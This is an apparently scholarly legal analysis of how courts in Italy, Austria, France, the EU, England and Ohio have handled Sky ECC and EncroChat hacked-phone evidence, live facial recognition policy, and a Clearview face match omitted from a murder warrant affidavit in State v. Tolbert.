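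Later decisions narrowed the safeguard. The main account of them is *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026) by Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers. The group's founders, including Lödden and Reisinger, represent the man in the Luxembourg case, so they have an interest in how other courts read these rulings. The group reports that the Court of Cassation relied on the Joint Chambers judgments when it refused to let an Italian court review how France had gathered the evidence. In *Calvaruso*, decided in October 2025, the Court of Cassation held that a defendant may complain in Italy about a breach of defence rights abroad only after exhausting the remedies in the state that executed the EIO. Like the Strasbourg decision, this directs the defendant to remedies in France.

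### The Catanzaro judgment

The defendants in the "Ostro-Amaranto" proceedings in Catanzaro, southern Italy, tried to show that there was no French remedy to exhaust. Prosecutors accused them of crimes connected with the Gallace clan, a mafia group from Guardavalle in Calabria. Italy had sent France three EIOs for the messages of user IDs that investigators attributed to people in Italy. These messages were the core of the evidence on almost every charge.

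The defence first challenged the data, arguing that the interception was indiscriminate. Its lawyers also pointed out that Italy had no forensic copy, only spreadsheets with gaps in the message sequence and missing metadata. They added that people had shared devices, so an ID did not reliably identify a person. One would expect such faults to matter when software extracts a few users' chats from hundreds of millions of messages, because the extraction may have caused the gaps. The objections initially failed.

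In January 2026 the defence asked the judge to issue her own EIO. Prosecutors usually request these orders, but a defendant may also do so. The lawyers wanted France to preserve the file of its Sky ECC investigation, which is formally against "X", so that the Italian defendants could exercise their rights there. They also wanted to know whether anyone had told the people affected that France had recognised and executed the three Italian orders. They documented that French authorities had ignored their earlier requests or refused them because the applicants were not parties in France.

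Judge Gilda Danila Romano granted the request within two weeks. Prosecutors could not get her to revoke the decision, and on 9 June the Italian Court of Cassation dismissed their appeal. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Intercettazioni “Sky ecc” congelate per i narcos della 'ndrangheta* (2026) said this defeat risked a domino effect.

France refused to execute the order. According to Joint Defense Team, the French authorities replied that the data was not at risk of being lost because the French proceedings were still pending and the parties could consult the file. The Italian defendants were not parties, so the reply supported their complaint. The Italian court also received a list, through Eurojust, of all the EIOs between the two countries, many of which had never been executed. France also pointed to a "spontaneous" handover of material to Italy in November 2024. Judge Romano held that an informal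 transfer cannot replace an EIO, which comes with a formal recognition decision and notice to the people concerned.

On 9 October 2026, in judgment no. 320/2026, she removed the Sky ECC chats from the case file because the defendants could not get a court in either country to review how the data had been gathered and transferred. The written reasons followed on 6 November. *Ostro, il crollo delle chat Sky-ECC travolhe le accuse ai narcos* (Anastasi, 2026), a newspaper report on the reasons, gives the same explanation and adds that the prosecution did not have sufficient proof beyond the chats.

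Judge Romano acquitted 34 defendants and convicted 16, with sentences from eight months to more than eight years, according to CN24TV's *Processo Ostro, sedici condanne e trentaquattro assoluzioni in abbreviato* (2026). Every charge that rested only on the chats failed, including membership of a mafia-type association, and the alleged head of the clan was acquitted. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Processo Ostro, maxi assoluzioni per i Gallace, condanne per ex amministratori* (2026) reported that the former deputy mayor of Badolato, a nearby town, was convicted. The vote-buying charge from Badolato survived because prosecutors had ordinary evidence for it.

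The judgment looks like a break with the Court of Cassation, but it can also be read as applying *Calvaruso*. If a defendant must first use the remedies in France, an Italian judge has to decide what happens when France has none. Judge Romano went further than the Court of Justice's EncroChat test, which depends on whether the accused can comment effectively on decisive evidence. The Catanzaro defendants could read the chats and dispute what they meant, but they had no judge who could decide whether the interception had been lawful.

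The judge did not find that French police lacked authority. She would have excluded the evidence even if the interception had been lawful, which is a serious objection to the result, given how much evidence was lost. The counterargument is that nobody can tell whether the interception was lawful while every court declines to review it. The judgment is not final, and a higher court may well prefer to wait for the Court of Justice.

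### The Austrian test

Austria's Constitutional Court took a different approach on 8 October 2026, the day before the Catanzaro verdict. The lawyer Sven Thorstensen, who has two cases of this kind before the court, summarised its ruling in a press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026). The three applicants' cases concern Sky ECC, EncroChat and ANOM, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran. On Thorstensen's account, Austrian courts may use chat logs from foreign authorities if doing so is compatible with fundamental rights in Austria, so they must check in each case whether the foreign authorities breached those rights in collecting the messages. The press release cites the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8 of the European Convention and the right to data protection in Austria's Data Protection Act.

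A judge asks whether the same operation, if Austrian police had carried it out in Austria, would have violated a constitutional right in a way that bars the evidence. A breach of an ordinary rule in the Austrian code of criminal procedure would not be enough.

Thorstensen's summary is not entirely consistent on the consequences. He first writes that a disproportionate interference can lead to exclusion, which leaves judges much more room than his later statement that courts may not use the chats if foreign authorities violated these rights. The ruling has not yet excluded any evidence, because Austria's Supreme Court still has to apply the test to the three applicants.

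The Austrian approach avoids the French courts. A judge in Vienna does not need to know whether police in Roubaix complied with French law, only what they did and how many people it affected, and most of that is public. The approach also covers ANOM, where a remedy in France would be of no use because the data came from the United States and Lithuania. But it leaves unanswered whether the French authorisation was valid under French law, and any question that depends on the secret technical file.

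### The French reference to the Court of Justice

On 16 September 2025 the French Court of Cassation referred the German defendant's appeal to Luxembourg, where it became case C-625/25, *Prudniez*. Article 14(1) of the EIO directive requires states to provide remedies equivalent to those available in a similar domestic case. The French court asked whether this article, read with the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, prevents French law from denying any remedy in France to a person against whom another state uses the evidence. The journal eucrim's *Case C-625/25* also lists the principle of equivalence among the issues. The French court noted that the answer could have significant consequences for prosecutions in several EU states that rely on Sky ECC data.

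According to the defence lawyers' *SkyECC before the CJEU* (Joint Defense Team, 2026), Sweden, the Czech Republic and France submitted observations opposing a remedy in France, while Estonia and the European Commission argued that Article 47 requires one. France's position is awkward beside the Strasbourg decision, where the applicants lost because France had a remedy for them.

One of Sweden's two arguments is that Article 14(1) does not oblige France to create such a remedy if French law has none in a comparable domestic case. The outcome then depends largely on which domestic case is used for comparison. The man in Germany is worse off than the defendant in Nancy, who could ask for the Lille file, but he may not be worse off than someone in France who is not a defendant in any case. Article 47 could make that choice unnecessary, because it guarantees a remedy whether or not domestic cases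 have one.

Sweden also argues that review by the German trial court protects the defendant sufficiently. A German court can examine the EIO, the authorship of the messages and the fairness of the trial. The lawyers reply that it has no jurisdiction to decide whether French police acted lawfully in France, and the case law supports them on this point.

Advocate General Andrea Biondi largely sided with Estonia and the Commission, Crimesite reported on 5 December 2026. In his view, a defendant abroad should in principle have the same means of challenging the interception as a defendant in a comparable French case. German or Dutch judges may trust that French police followed the rules and need not investigate French methods. But some court must be able to review what the police did, so France, where the interception took place, has to allow that review.

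Biondi does not think that the lack of a remedy automatically means the evidence must be excluded. He thus accepts the Catanzaro judge's main criticism but does not endorse her solution. If the Court agrees with him, prosecutors appealing her judgment could argue that the defendants should now seek a remedy in France and that the chats should stay in the file meanwhile. He also does not say that the hack was unlawful or the messages unreliable.

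The Court of Justice has not ruled. It often follows its Advocates General, but even a judgment along Biondi's lines would leave much unsettled. Nobody knows what a French procedure for foreign defendants would look like, or whether their lawyers would see technical information that France has so far withheld. Equal treatment may give foreign defendants little, because *EncroChat* cites scholars who say that French defendants do not get the raw files either and work from transcripts selected by investigators. It is also unclear what a trial court in Germany or Italy would have to do if a French judge found the interception unlawful after a conviction.

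### Why data from a joint investigation team may be different

Biondi's opinion concerns evidence that France sent abroad in response to an EIO. But many of the Dutch Sky ECC cases depend on data that the Netherlands obtained through its joint investigation team with France and Belgium, and Crimesite notes that partly different rules apply. Team members share what they gather without formal requests. Under Article 3, the EIO directive does not cover evidence-gathering within a joint team, so a defendant in Amsterdam cannot simply rely on the remedies in Article 14.

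A Dutch defendant may still have an argument under Article 47 of the Charter, which does not depend on the EIO directive but applies only where a state is implementing EU law. His position is weaker in one respect than a German defendant's, because Dutch specialists helped to develop the decryption technique, yet Dutch courts have referred questions about lawfulness to the French system. Reisinger reads Biondi's opinion as meaning that Dutch suspects must be able to go to a French court whatever the procedural route, and says that some of his clients already have cases there.

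Informal exchange creates a similar difficulty outside joint teams, as the "spontaneous" French handover to Italy showed. A proposal on the EIO by the European Commission (2026) lists, among the gaps in the directive, the use of previously exchanged police information as evidence and the definition of "interception of telecommunications". Until legislators or the Court of Justice close the first gap, a defendant's access to a remedy may depend on which channel the police used to send his messages.

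## EncroChat trials and live facial recognition in England and Wales

British prosecutors also asked France for EncroChat data through a European Investigation Order, but English judges spent little time on whether French police could lawfully gather it. They had to apply a British rule that bars intercepted communications from evidence, with an exception for stored ones. Whether a jury could read the chats therefore depended on whether the phone was storing or transmitting each message when the French software copied it.

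In live facial recognition, police cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares them with a watchlist of images of people whom police want to find. Claimants have challenged the legal basis of the tool itself in two civil cases, winning the first in 2020 and losing the second in 2026. Neither case arose from a prosecution, so the courts did not decide what a criminal judge should do with evidence from an unlawful deployment.

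### Why intercepted messages stay out of English trials

British police can tap a phone under a warrant, but they may generally use what they hear only as intelligence. No other European country has such a framework, according to the Court of Appeal's *A, B, D & C v Regina* (2021), the leading English decision on EncroChat. The framework is meant to keep interception techniques secret, not to protect suspects. Emma Sweeting of the National Crime Agency (NCA) explained the practice to a French officer in a January 2020 email, which appears in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *SF and Ors v NCA* (2023). If an intercepted message gives a time and place, officers can carry out surveillance there and tell the court what they saw.

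Section 56 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 bars anyone from putting before a court evidence that discloses the content of an intercepted communication and allows people to infer that it came from "interception-related conduct". That phrase covers interception by British officials that would be a crime without a warrant, and forbidden requests for foreign authorities to intercept communications.

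Schedule 3 to the Act lifts the ban for a communication "stored in or by" a telecommunications system if the interception had the right authority. One such authority is a targeted equipment interference warrant, which lets officers hack a device. A targeted interception warrant, the traditional kind for phone taps, does not lift the ban.

Under the Act, a person intercepts a message by making its content available to an outsider while the message "is being transmitted" or while the system is storing it before or after transmission. Both sides agreed that the EncroChat hack was an interception. The NCA had an equipment interference warrant, so the prosecution's main argument was that the phones were storing the messages when the implant took them.

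### Where the messages were when the implant copied them

Four defendants known as A, B, C and D asked Mr Justice Dove, sitting in Liverpool, to exclude the EncroChat material before their trial. He heard evidence over 15 days in late 2020 and ruled against them on 4 January 2021. He accepted that French police had all the authority they needed under French law.

An EncroChat phone archived messages in a database named Realm and kept current ones in RAM, a faster, temporary memory. The implant first copied the archive, which typically held the last seven days of messages. It then collected new messages from RAM as the phone handled them. A message could stay in RAM for a long time, because the phone moved it to Realm only when the user closed the app or switched the phone off.

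Dove concluded that the implant had not caught messages in transit, partly because the copies were unencrypted. EncroChat encrypted every message before it left the sender's phone and decrypted it only on the receiver's. Copies from receiving phones also included the nickname the receiver had saved for the sender. The sender had never transmitted that name, so the receiving phone must have added it after the message arrived.

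According to the defence, no witness knew exactly how the implant worked. But evidence from the defence expert, Mr Campbell, and an NCA cyber crime officer, Luke Shrimpton, pointed to the same two-stage process. They disagreed more about how to describe the process than about how it worked. The defence experts treated a message in RAM as already being transmitted, since the phone has to hold it there to send it.

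Matthew Ryder, for the defendants, argued that transmission starts when the user presses "send" and ends when the recipient can read the message. On that view the implant caught the new messages in transit, because the sender had probably already pressed "send" and the recipient could not yet see the text. He added that a phone shows a caller's name before the call begins, so the nickname did not prove that transmission was over.

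### Why the Court of Appeal called them stored

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 5 February 2021. It held that "transmission" and "stored" are ordinary English words, which Parliament had not tied to any particular kind of memory. A judge should find out how the system works and then ask whether it was storing the message at the moment of interception. Experts can explain the system, but they do not decide what the Act means. The judges thought the experts had wrongly assumed that every step a phone needs to send a message is part of transmitting it. They compared sending a message to posting a letter, which the sender has to write, put in an envelope and stamp before transmission begins at the post box.

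On this reading, transmission begins when the phone sends out the finished, encrypted message and ends when that message reaches the other phone, before decryption. Whatever stays on the sender's phone is a copy or a draft. The implant took readable text, and EncroChat carried only encrypted text, so the implant could not have taken what was in transit. It made no difference how quickly the implant copied the text, even if the encrypted version was still travelling.

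This is a natural reading of the Act, but it makes the ban easy to avoid. If police hack the phones at both ends, they can follow a conversation almost as it happens and use it as evidence. Some EncroChat messages reached the NCA within 20 minutes. If police tap the line between the same phones, they can use the conversation only as intelligence, although the intrusion is much the same. The court reasoned that Parliament wanted to keep phone taps secret and saw less need for secrecy about hacking. That reasoning fits EncroChat poorly, because France treats this hacking technique as a defence secret.

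The judges doubted that the handsets were part of the telecommunications system, though both sides had agreed that they were. They did not decide the point. Ruling that the handsets were outside the system would not have helped the defence, because copying their contents would then not have been interception and section 56 would not have applied.

The court also left open whether section 56 bars the product of an interception that foreign police carry out abroad. Dove thought it did not, because the Act covers only interception by conduct within the United Kingdom, and the French had acted in France. An English trial based on Sky ECC messages could depend on this question, because police took those messages from traffic passing through the servers.

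### Section 78 in the EncroChat trials

Even when the Investigatory Powers Act allows evidence, the defence can ask the judge to exclude it as unfair under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act. In 2020 defendant C challenged the British European Investigation Order (EIO) in the High Court. The judges rejected his claim and observed that he had "an adequate alternative remedy" in section 78, according to the lawyer Thomas Ross's article *EncroChat*.

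Dove refused to exclude the messages under section 78 or to halt the prosecution as an abuse of process, and the defendants did not appeal either decision. The Court of Appeal described their search for an abuse as "rather conjectural" and suggested that other trial judges could deal with similar attempts more quickly.

The court also commented on section 78. The defendants said that the NCA had broken the Act's rules on asking foreign authorities for interception. The court found no breach, and said that even a breach would not have taken the messages outside the exception for stored communications. It said a breach might have supported an argument under section 78, but that excluding evidence Parliament had clearly made admissible would be "a surprising exercise of that power". This was a side remark, since the section 78 ruling was not under appeal, but it has probably discouraged trial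 judges from excluding such evidence.

Other defendants presented further expert evidence in *Atkinson*, but the messages remained admissible. The Court of Appeal's *R v Murray & Others* (2023) lists *Atkinson* as the second of the two decisions that settled the key points of principle. By September 2024, every attempt to exclude EncroChat material in a criminal trial had failed, according to the Court of Appeal's *Connor Palmer & Ors v National Crime Agency* (2024). Defendants in Berlin, by contrast, won at first instance, but higher courts reversed those rulings.

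### The challenge to the warrant

Criminal judges had to start by assuming that the NCA's warrant was lawful. Challenges to it belonged in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about official surveillance. Eleven defendants alleged there that the NCA had misled Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who approved the warrant on 26 March 2020. If they were right, the authorisation had the same kind of defect as in *Tolbert*.

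The NCA had told Leveson that the implant would collect messages only once the phones had stored them. Its evidence for this was thin. At a meeting at Europol in February 2020, the French would not formally describe their technique. Sweeting typed out her understanding of it and showed her laptop to Jérémy Décou, the French officer directing the investigation. By her account, he read the text and confirmed it. Décou had told her earlier that he was "not a technician" and that his English was bad. An early version of her notes from the meeting included "Need both TEI and TI", meaning both kinds of warrant. The NCA also had EncroChat phones and could have let the implant infect one, which might have shown how it worked, but it did not try.

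The Tribunal ruled for the NCA on 11 May 2023. It accepted the core of Sweeting's account, including that she had refrained from asking for formal confirmation because she knew the French would not give it, not because she feared the answer. The Tribunal said that even if Leveson had doubted the description of the method, he would "inevitably" have granted the warrant and left any problem of admissibility to the criminal courts.

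The claimants' expert, Professor Anderson, reported that the implant intercepted messages in transit. The Tribunal disregarded his report in deciding whether to set the warrant aside, even assuming it was accurate, because the question was whether the NCA had been candid and made reasonable inquiries when it applied. The Tribunal relied on *Daly*, in which police found no cannabis at a property they had searched because thermal images showed unusual heat. If such a mistake invalidated a warrant, officers could never safely act on one. The same reasoning would seem to protect a warrant based on a software match that later proved wrong, provided that the police had disclosed their doubts about the match.

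Another argument was that some 9,000 British users were too many for a targeted warrant. The Act lets one warrant cover the equipment of several people for "a single investigation or operation", and the Tribunal held that an investigation into the criminal use of EncroChat qualified. Before the application, a lawyer in the Commissioner's office had said that the NCA's claim that EncroChat was used exclusively for crime was "expressed in surprisingly absolute terms". Investigators later examined 7,407 phones and found no clear link to crime on 294, of which 173 had no content. The Tribunal did not regard the 294 phones as evidence of innocent use.

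The Tribunal refused permission to appeal in September 2023, Computer Weekly reported, and the Court of Appeal refused it a year later. The claimants' remaining human rights complaints were to wait until the Crown Court cases ended. The Tribunal has also not decided whether the NCA stayed within the terms of the warrant, and the expert's evidence could still matter on that issue.

### Bridges and the cameras in South Wales

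The police have never had to show that a specific Act of Parliament authorises live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, a man scanned by the cameras argued that the force had breached his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He was not on the watchlist, and officers had not stopped him. The High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) sets out how the courts dealt with his claim.

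The judges at first instance held that the common law lets police use the cameras as part of their duty to prevent and detect crime. Officers need a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or DNA swabs, but scanning a face involves no contact. Nobody disputed this on appeal. The scan still interfered with private life because the software extracts biometric data that identifies a person, even if it discards the data almost at once.

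Article 8 allows such an interference only if it is "in accordance with the law", which requires the police to have published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the South Wales rules failed this test because they left too much to individual officers on what it called the "who" and "where" questions. The force could place on its watchlist suspects, people wanted on warrants and "other persons where intelligence is required", a category that could include almost anyone. Its documents also contained no criteria for where the cameras could go.

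The claimant lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. South Wales Police had the power to use the cameras and had not used them excessively, but the rules governing their use were too loose. A force could fix this by writing a better policy, and the court declined to dictate its contents.

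### Thompson and Carlo and the London policy

Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. Facial recognition software matched him to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a copy of his passport photograph on his phone.

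Thompson brought a claim with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who had stayed away from a protest at the King's Coronation because police planned to use live facial recognition there. The Metropolitan Police accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and replaced it in September 2024. In December, Thompson settled his complaint about the old policy in return for a payment, and the court never ruled on the stop. The remaining challenge was to the new policy.

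The claimants argued only that the new policy left officers too free to decide where to deploy the cameras, in breach of Article 8 and of the rights to free expression and assembly in Articles 10 and 11. They accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate.

The policy allows cameras at hotspots, at events or infrastructure that need protection, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The dispute was mainly about crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres and treats one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, estimated that hotspots and the access routes to them could cover 85% of the police district. The police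 replied that he had counted private property and the Thames, and that cameras could physically stand in hotspots covering only 7.6% of London. When Utley counted only roads and paths, his estimate was 62%.

The High Court refused to admit his reports. The share of a city that a policy covers does not settle whether the policy is lawful, so the percentage did not show whether officers could choose locations on a whim. The EncroChat judges had treated the defence experts in much the same way. In both disputes, the defence or the claimants offered technical evidence on what the judges regarded as a question about the meaning of a legal text.

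On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It held that the rules on why, whom and where police may scan have to be read together. Suspects in less serious cases can go on a hotspot watchlist only if an authorising officer has identified their type of alleged offence as a problem there. The officer must also refuse any disproportionate deployment. Some groups, including people wanted by the courts and those suspected of serious crime, may be on the list for any crime hotspot in London, but the judges thought the other limits sufficient for these groups. They also noted that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not suggested any specific safeguard that the policy lacked.

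The scale of the scanning did not change the result. In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the cameras compared about 1.7 million faces with watchlists averaging 15,537 people. From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person.

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. According to the judgment, police records listed watchlists of identical size for different places, and the judges accepted that the force might have used the same list twice, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that each list is tailored to its location. They would not rule on this because the claimants had not pleaded it and it concerned how police applied the policy. The court also said the claimants had barely developed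 their argument that the cameras went disproportionately to areas with large ethnic minority communities. A later claimant could raise either point with better evidence. The ruling covers only the London policy, so a person scanned elsewhere could still argue that the local force's rules have the gaps found in South Wales.

### What an unlawful deployment would mean at a criminal trial

Even if Thompson and Carlo had won, the ruling would not have decided whether a jury could hear about a knife that police found on a man the cameras had led them to. The High Court was reviewing a policy against the Convention, whereas a trial judge applying section 78 asks how admitting a piece of evidence would affect the fairness of the trial. The section 56 ban could have excluded the EncroChat messages, however fair the trial, if they had counted as intercepted in transit. That ban concerns communications,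 and there is no equivalent rule for face scans.

Often there would be no facial recognition evidence to exclude, because an alert is an investigative lead. If a court has already issued a warrant for someone's arrest over an old burglary, the proof of the burglary comes from elsewhere, and the warrant gives police grounds to arrest them without relying on the camera.

The defence has a stronger argument about the knife, which is derived evidence, because without the scan officers might never have stopped the man. A judge would probably still admit it, as with the Cleveland pistol, especially because the officers were following a published policy whose faults were the responsibility of those who wrote it. The Court of Appeal's remarks in the EncroChat case also support admitting the knife, since the judges treated a breach of the rules on foreign requests as, at most, the start of an argument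 under section 78.

The defence would have a better case if officers had disregarded the policy. Under the London rules, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and should normally make further inquiries first. If they searched a man solely because of an alert, the fault would lie in their conduct towards him, which is easier to connect with the fairness of his trial than a badly drafted policy provision on hotspots.

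A defendant might have trouble proving that he should never have been on a watchlist. To protect privacy, the London policy requires police to delete each list within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the camera footage within 31 days, though officers must keep logs of the planning and conduct of each deployment.

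## State v. Tolbert and the face match missing from a warrant application

The Cleveland murder case depends on one paragraph of an affidavit, the sworn statement a detective gave a judge to get a search warrant, whereas the English litigation over live cameras concerned rules that police had published. The trial judge has excluded the pistol twice, and the State's second appeal appears to be undecided.

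### From the street cameras to the face search

Paramedics found Blake Story dead in his bathtub on 15 February 2024, the day after the shooting. Detectives used the city's street cameras to trace his last evening. Story was walking south on East 152nd Street when a man in a dark Adidas top and trousers came out from between two apartment buildings and walked ahead of him. Near number 403 the man turned into a driveway, let Story go past, then followed and shot him. Five to ten minutes later the man came back in different trousers, seemed to look for something on the ground, and ran off towards number 403.

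Detectives kept watching number 403, and six days after the shooting they sent the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center stills of the man they had seen going to the shop. The center's Clearview search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Tolbert's lawyer, Fallon (2024), attached the Clearview report to *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected*. Six of the report's eight links lead to Instagram and YouTube, and two lead to galleries inside Clearview's application. In an email that reached the lead detective, Michael Legg, the center called Tolbert a "likely match" because the face in the still resembled his booking photo.

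The police theory depended on two comparisons. Detectives judged by eye that the man in the shop was the gunman, and the software and an analyst then linked him to Tolbert. Nobody ran the film of the killing through Clearview. Most of the litigation is about the second comparison, although the first is at least as open to doubt, since six days had passed since the killing and the police had no clear view of the gunman's face.

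### What the detective told the judge

In paragraph 20 of his affidavit, Legg swore that police, using the Fusion Center, had "received an identification" of the unidentified man from the recovered surveillance video, and had learned that he was on parole at Apartment 1 of number 403. He did not mention facial recognition or the photographs of other people. As the defence later pointed out, he also did not make clear which video he meant. A judge could have taken this to mean that an intelligence office had recognised the gunman from film of the murder.

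The affidavit has other faults. The gunman runs north in paragraph 14 and south in paragraph 15. In paragraph 22, Legg referred to interviews held after police sealed the premises on 13 November 2022. That was fifteen months before Story died, so the passage looks like text left over from another case. The Court of Appeals did not discuss these errors, but they suggest that nobody read the affidavit closely before the judge signed the warrant.

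Under the disclaimer on every page of the Clearview report, investigators were to treat the results as leads and verify them. They were not to make an arrest on the results alone, share the document outside their agency, or use the results as evidence or in any court filing. According to Clearview's website terms, one set of results may include pictures of both the right person and lookalikes.

A vendor's disclaimer does not determine what a court may consider. A warrant requires only a fair probability that evidence will be found, and judges routinely issue warrants based on hearsay that might be inadmissible at trial. The results may therefore have been useful to the judge who signed the warrant, even though the disclaimer bars their use as trial evidence. The trial judge eventually held that the disclaimer's ban on using the results in court filings covers warrant applications. The State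 disagrees, and the ACLU argues that the warrant should fail either way.

The disclaimer matters mainly as proof of what Legg knew. He acknowledged at the hearing that he had received it, so he had written warning that a match was only a lead. But a detective who relied on a match and followed the disclaimer's last two instructions to the letter would have to hide the search from the judge. To comply with the whole disclaimer, he would have to investigate the person named and base the application on what he found. Legg used the match in the application and left out where it came from.

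### The trial judge's comparison with an anonymous informant

At the end of the hearing on 9 January 2025, the trial judge said he had signed hundreds of search warrants and knew that officers sometimes changed a detail, such as an informant's sex, to hide the informant's identity. He thought this case was different because the judge who signed the warrant had in effect received an anonymous tip from a source that had admitted its information was unreliable. He said it would have raised a red flag if the affidavit had disclosed that. He also objected to the mention of Tolbert's parole, calling it "a little poison", but was unsure whether it was important. He then excluded all the evidence from the apartment.

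American judges who weigh an informant's tip consider whether the informant is truthful and how they got the information. An anonymous caller leaves both unclear, so police normally have to confirm the tip before they act on it. The judge who signed the Cleveland warrant was in a similar position, unable to ask how good the match was or how it had been made. In one way the affidavit was worse than an anonymous tip, because a judge would know to be wary of an unnamed caller, while an "identification" from a law enforcement office sounds dependable.

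The comparison fits the software itself less well. A named analyst at a public agency ran the search, and the report survives, so an expert could examine the still, repeat the search and test the algorithm. Nobody can run such checks on a caller who has hung up. Software also cannot hold a grudge against a suspect. But a caller may have seen the killing or know where the gun is, whereas even a perfect face match would have shown detectives only who had gone to the shop.

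In *State v. Archambault*, a Minnesota judge weighed both a face match and a tip in a 2024 order, which the ACLU attached to its brief. Police were looking for a man who carried a television out of a Saint Paul clinic. Facial recognition software returned 20 booking photos. An analyst ruled out several by eye, decided that Gerald Archambault was possibly the man, and did not keep the results. The judge excluded the match because neither the software nor the procedure consistently produced accurate results, but he let the prosecution continue because an independent tip naming Archambault was enough for probable cause. He gave the tip more credit than the match, so comparing a match to a tip does not necessarily undervalue the match.

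The ACLU makes a closer comparison, to a hesitant eyewitness. In *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case, an officer swore that a witness had "recognized" a suspect from a photograph. The witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the man who threw a punch in a bar. A federal court found the officer's version misleading. The Fusion Center likewise reported a resemblance, which Legg presented as an identification.

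Even the comparison with an eyewitness may overstate the software's reliability. An eyewitness has seen the person, whereas Clearview searches more than 70 billion images, and a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. The ACLU cites research in which people trying to pick the right face from a list of possible matches were wrong half the time on average. It also notes that the face in the still is small and turned away, and that Tolbert is Black and false matches have been more common for Black people. The studies behind these error rates are several years old, and none of them tested this search. In its terms, Clearview cites federal testing that found its algorithm highly accurate, but acknowledges that it may be less accurate in real conditions.

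An anonymous tip needs corroboration, and here the police had some. They had been watching number 403 before anyone ran the search, and the man the software picked out was on parole there. If the software had picked the wrong man, he would be unlikely to live in that building, even if the matching picture came from a local collection of booking photos. The defence disputes the address, arguing that the report from the state's law enforcement database did not list the apartment. If the address was right, it is good evidence that Tolbert was the man in the shop, but not that the man in the shop shot Story.

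The ruling in Osorio's Kentucky case would probably not help Tolbert, because it forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Cleveland detectives had corroborating evidence, but the judge who signed the warrant did not know that some of it served to corroborate a face match suggested by software.

### The Franks test and the reversal of September 2025

The informant comparison was a reason to distrust the affidavit, but American judges cannot throw out evidence from a search for that reason alone. Tolbert had relied on *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision about officers who mislead the judge issuing a warrant. Under *Franks*, courts presume that an affidavit is truthful, so to get a hearing a defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant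 depended on it.

At the hearing, the defendant must prove the falsehood and the officer's state of mind by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely than not. Careless mistakes are not enough. In Ohio, an officer is reckless if they had serious doubts about whether a statement was true. If the defendant proves both, the court sets the false material aside. If what is left doesn't show probable cause, the warrant is void and the court excludes what the search produced.

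An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly disregarded whether it would. The defendant must also show that the missing fact would have defeated probable cause. The court tests this by adding the fact to the affidavit, whereas it would remove a lie, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about probable cause.

On 25 September 2025 the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's ruling because he had not decided whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was sufficient. It sent the case back for him to decide both questions.

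He also had to address a second argument, based on *State v. Castagnola*, a 2015 decision of the Ohio Supreme Court. A suspect had been recorded saying that he looked up his victim's address in court records. A detective inferred that the suspect had done this online and presented the inference as fact. A judge then approved a search of the suspect's computer, where police found child sexual abuse material. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have excluded that evidence. Officers may draw inferences, but the judge must be able to test the significant ones. An inference is more significant the more directly it bears on probable cause and the more complicated the reasoning behind it. Tolbert's lawyers say Legg made such an inference when he turned "likely match" into an identification.

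*Castagnola* can help a defendant more than *Franks* does. As the ACLU reads it, if the officer hid a significant inference intentionally or with conscious indifference, the court invalidates the warrant without considering whether the rest of the affidavit shows probable cause. If the officer was merely negligent, the court replaces the inference with the facts behind it and reconsiders probable cause.

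The 2025 appeal cancelled the first exclusion order and required the trial judge to decide again. It did not admit the evidence, though some accounts say it did. *Franks* and *Castagnola* are about what officers tell a judge, whatever tool they used, and the court laid down no rule on facial recognition. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, a student law review article, nevertheless attributes to the court a finding on using the technology to obtain a warrant.

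### The affidavit without paragraph 20

Without paragraph 20, the affidavit still describes a gunman who turned into the driveway of number 403 before the shooting and ran towards the building afterwards. It also describes a man with the same build, hair, clothing and walk coming from the area of number 403 six days later. In paragraph 21, Legg swore that he had seen this man leave and re-enter by the front entrance on 20 February.

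In the State's view, that was ordinary detective work, done with street cameras before any face search, and it was enough because police needed only a fair probability. The gunman changed his trousers within ten minutes, which suggests that he had somewhere close by to do it, and a killer might well keep the gun and clothes where he lived. In its second appeal, the State argues that paragraph 20 had "no bearing" on probable cause. It says the front door described in paragraph 21 leads only to Apartment 1, so seeing the suspect use that door linked him to that apartment.

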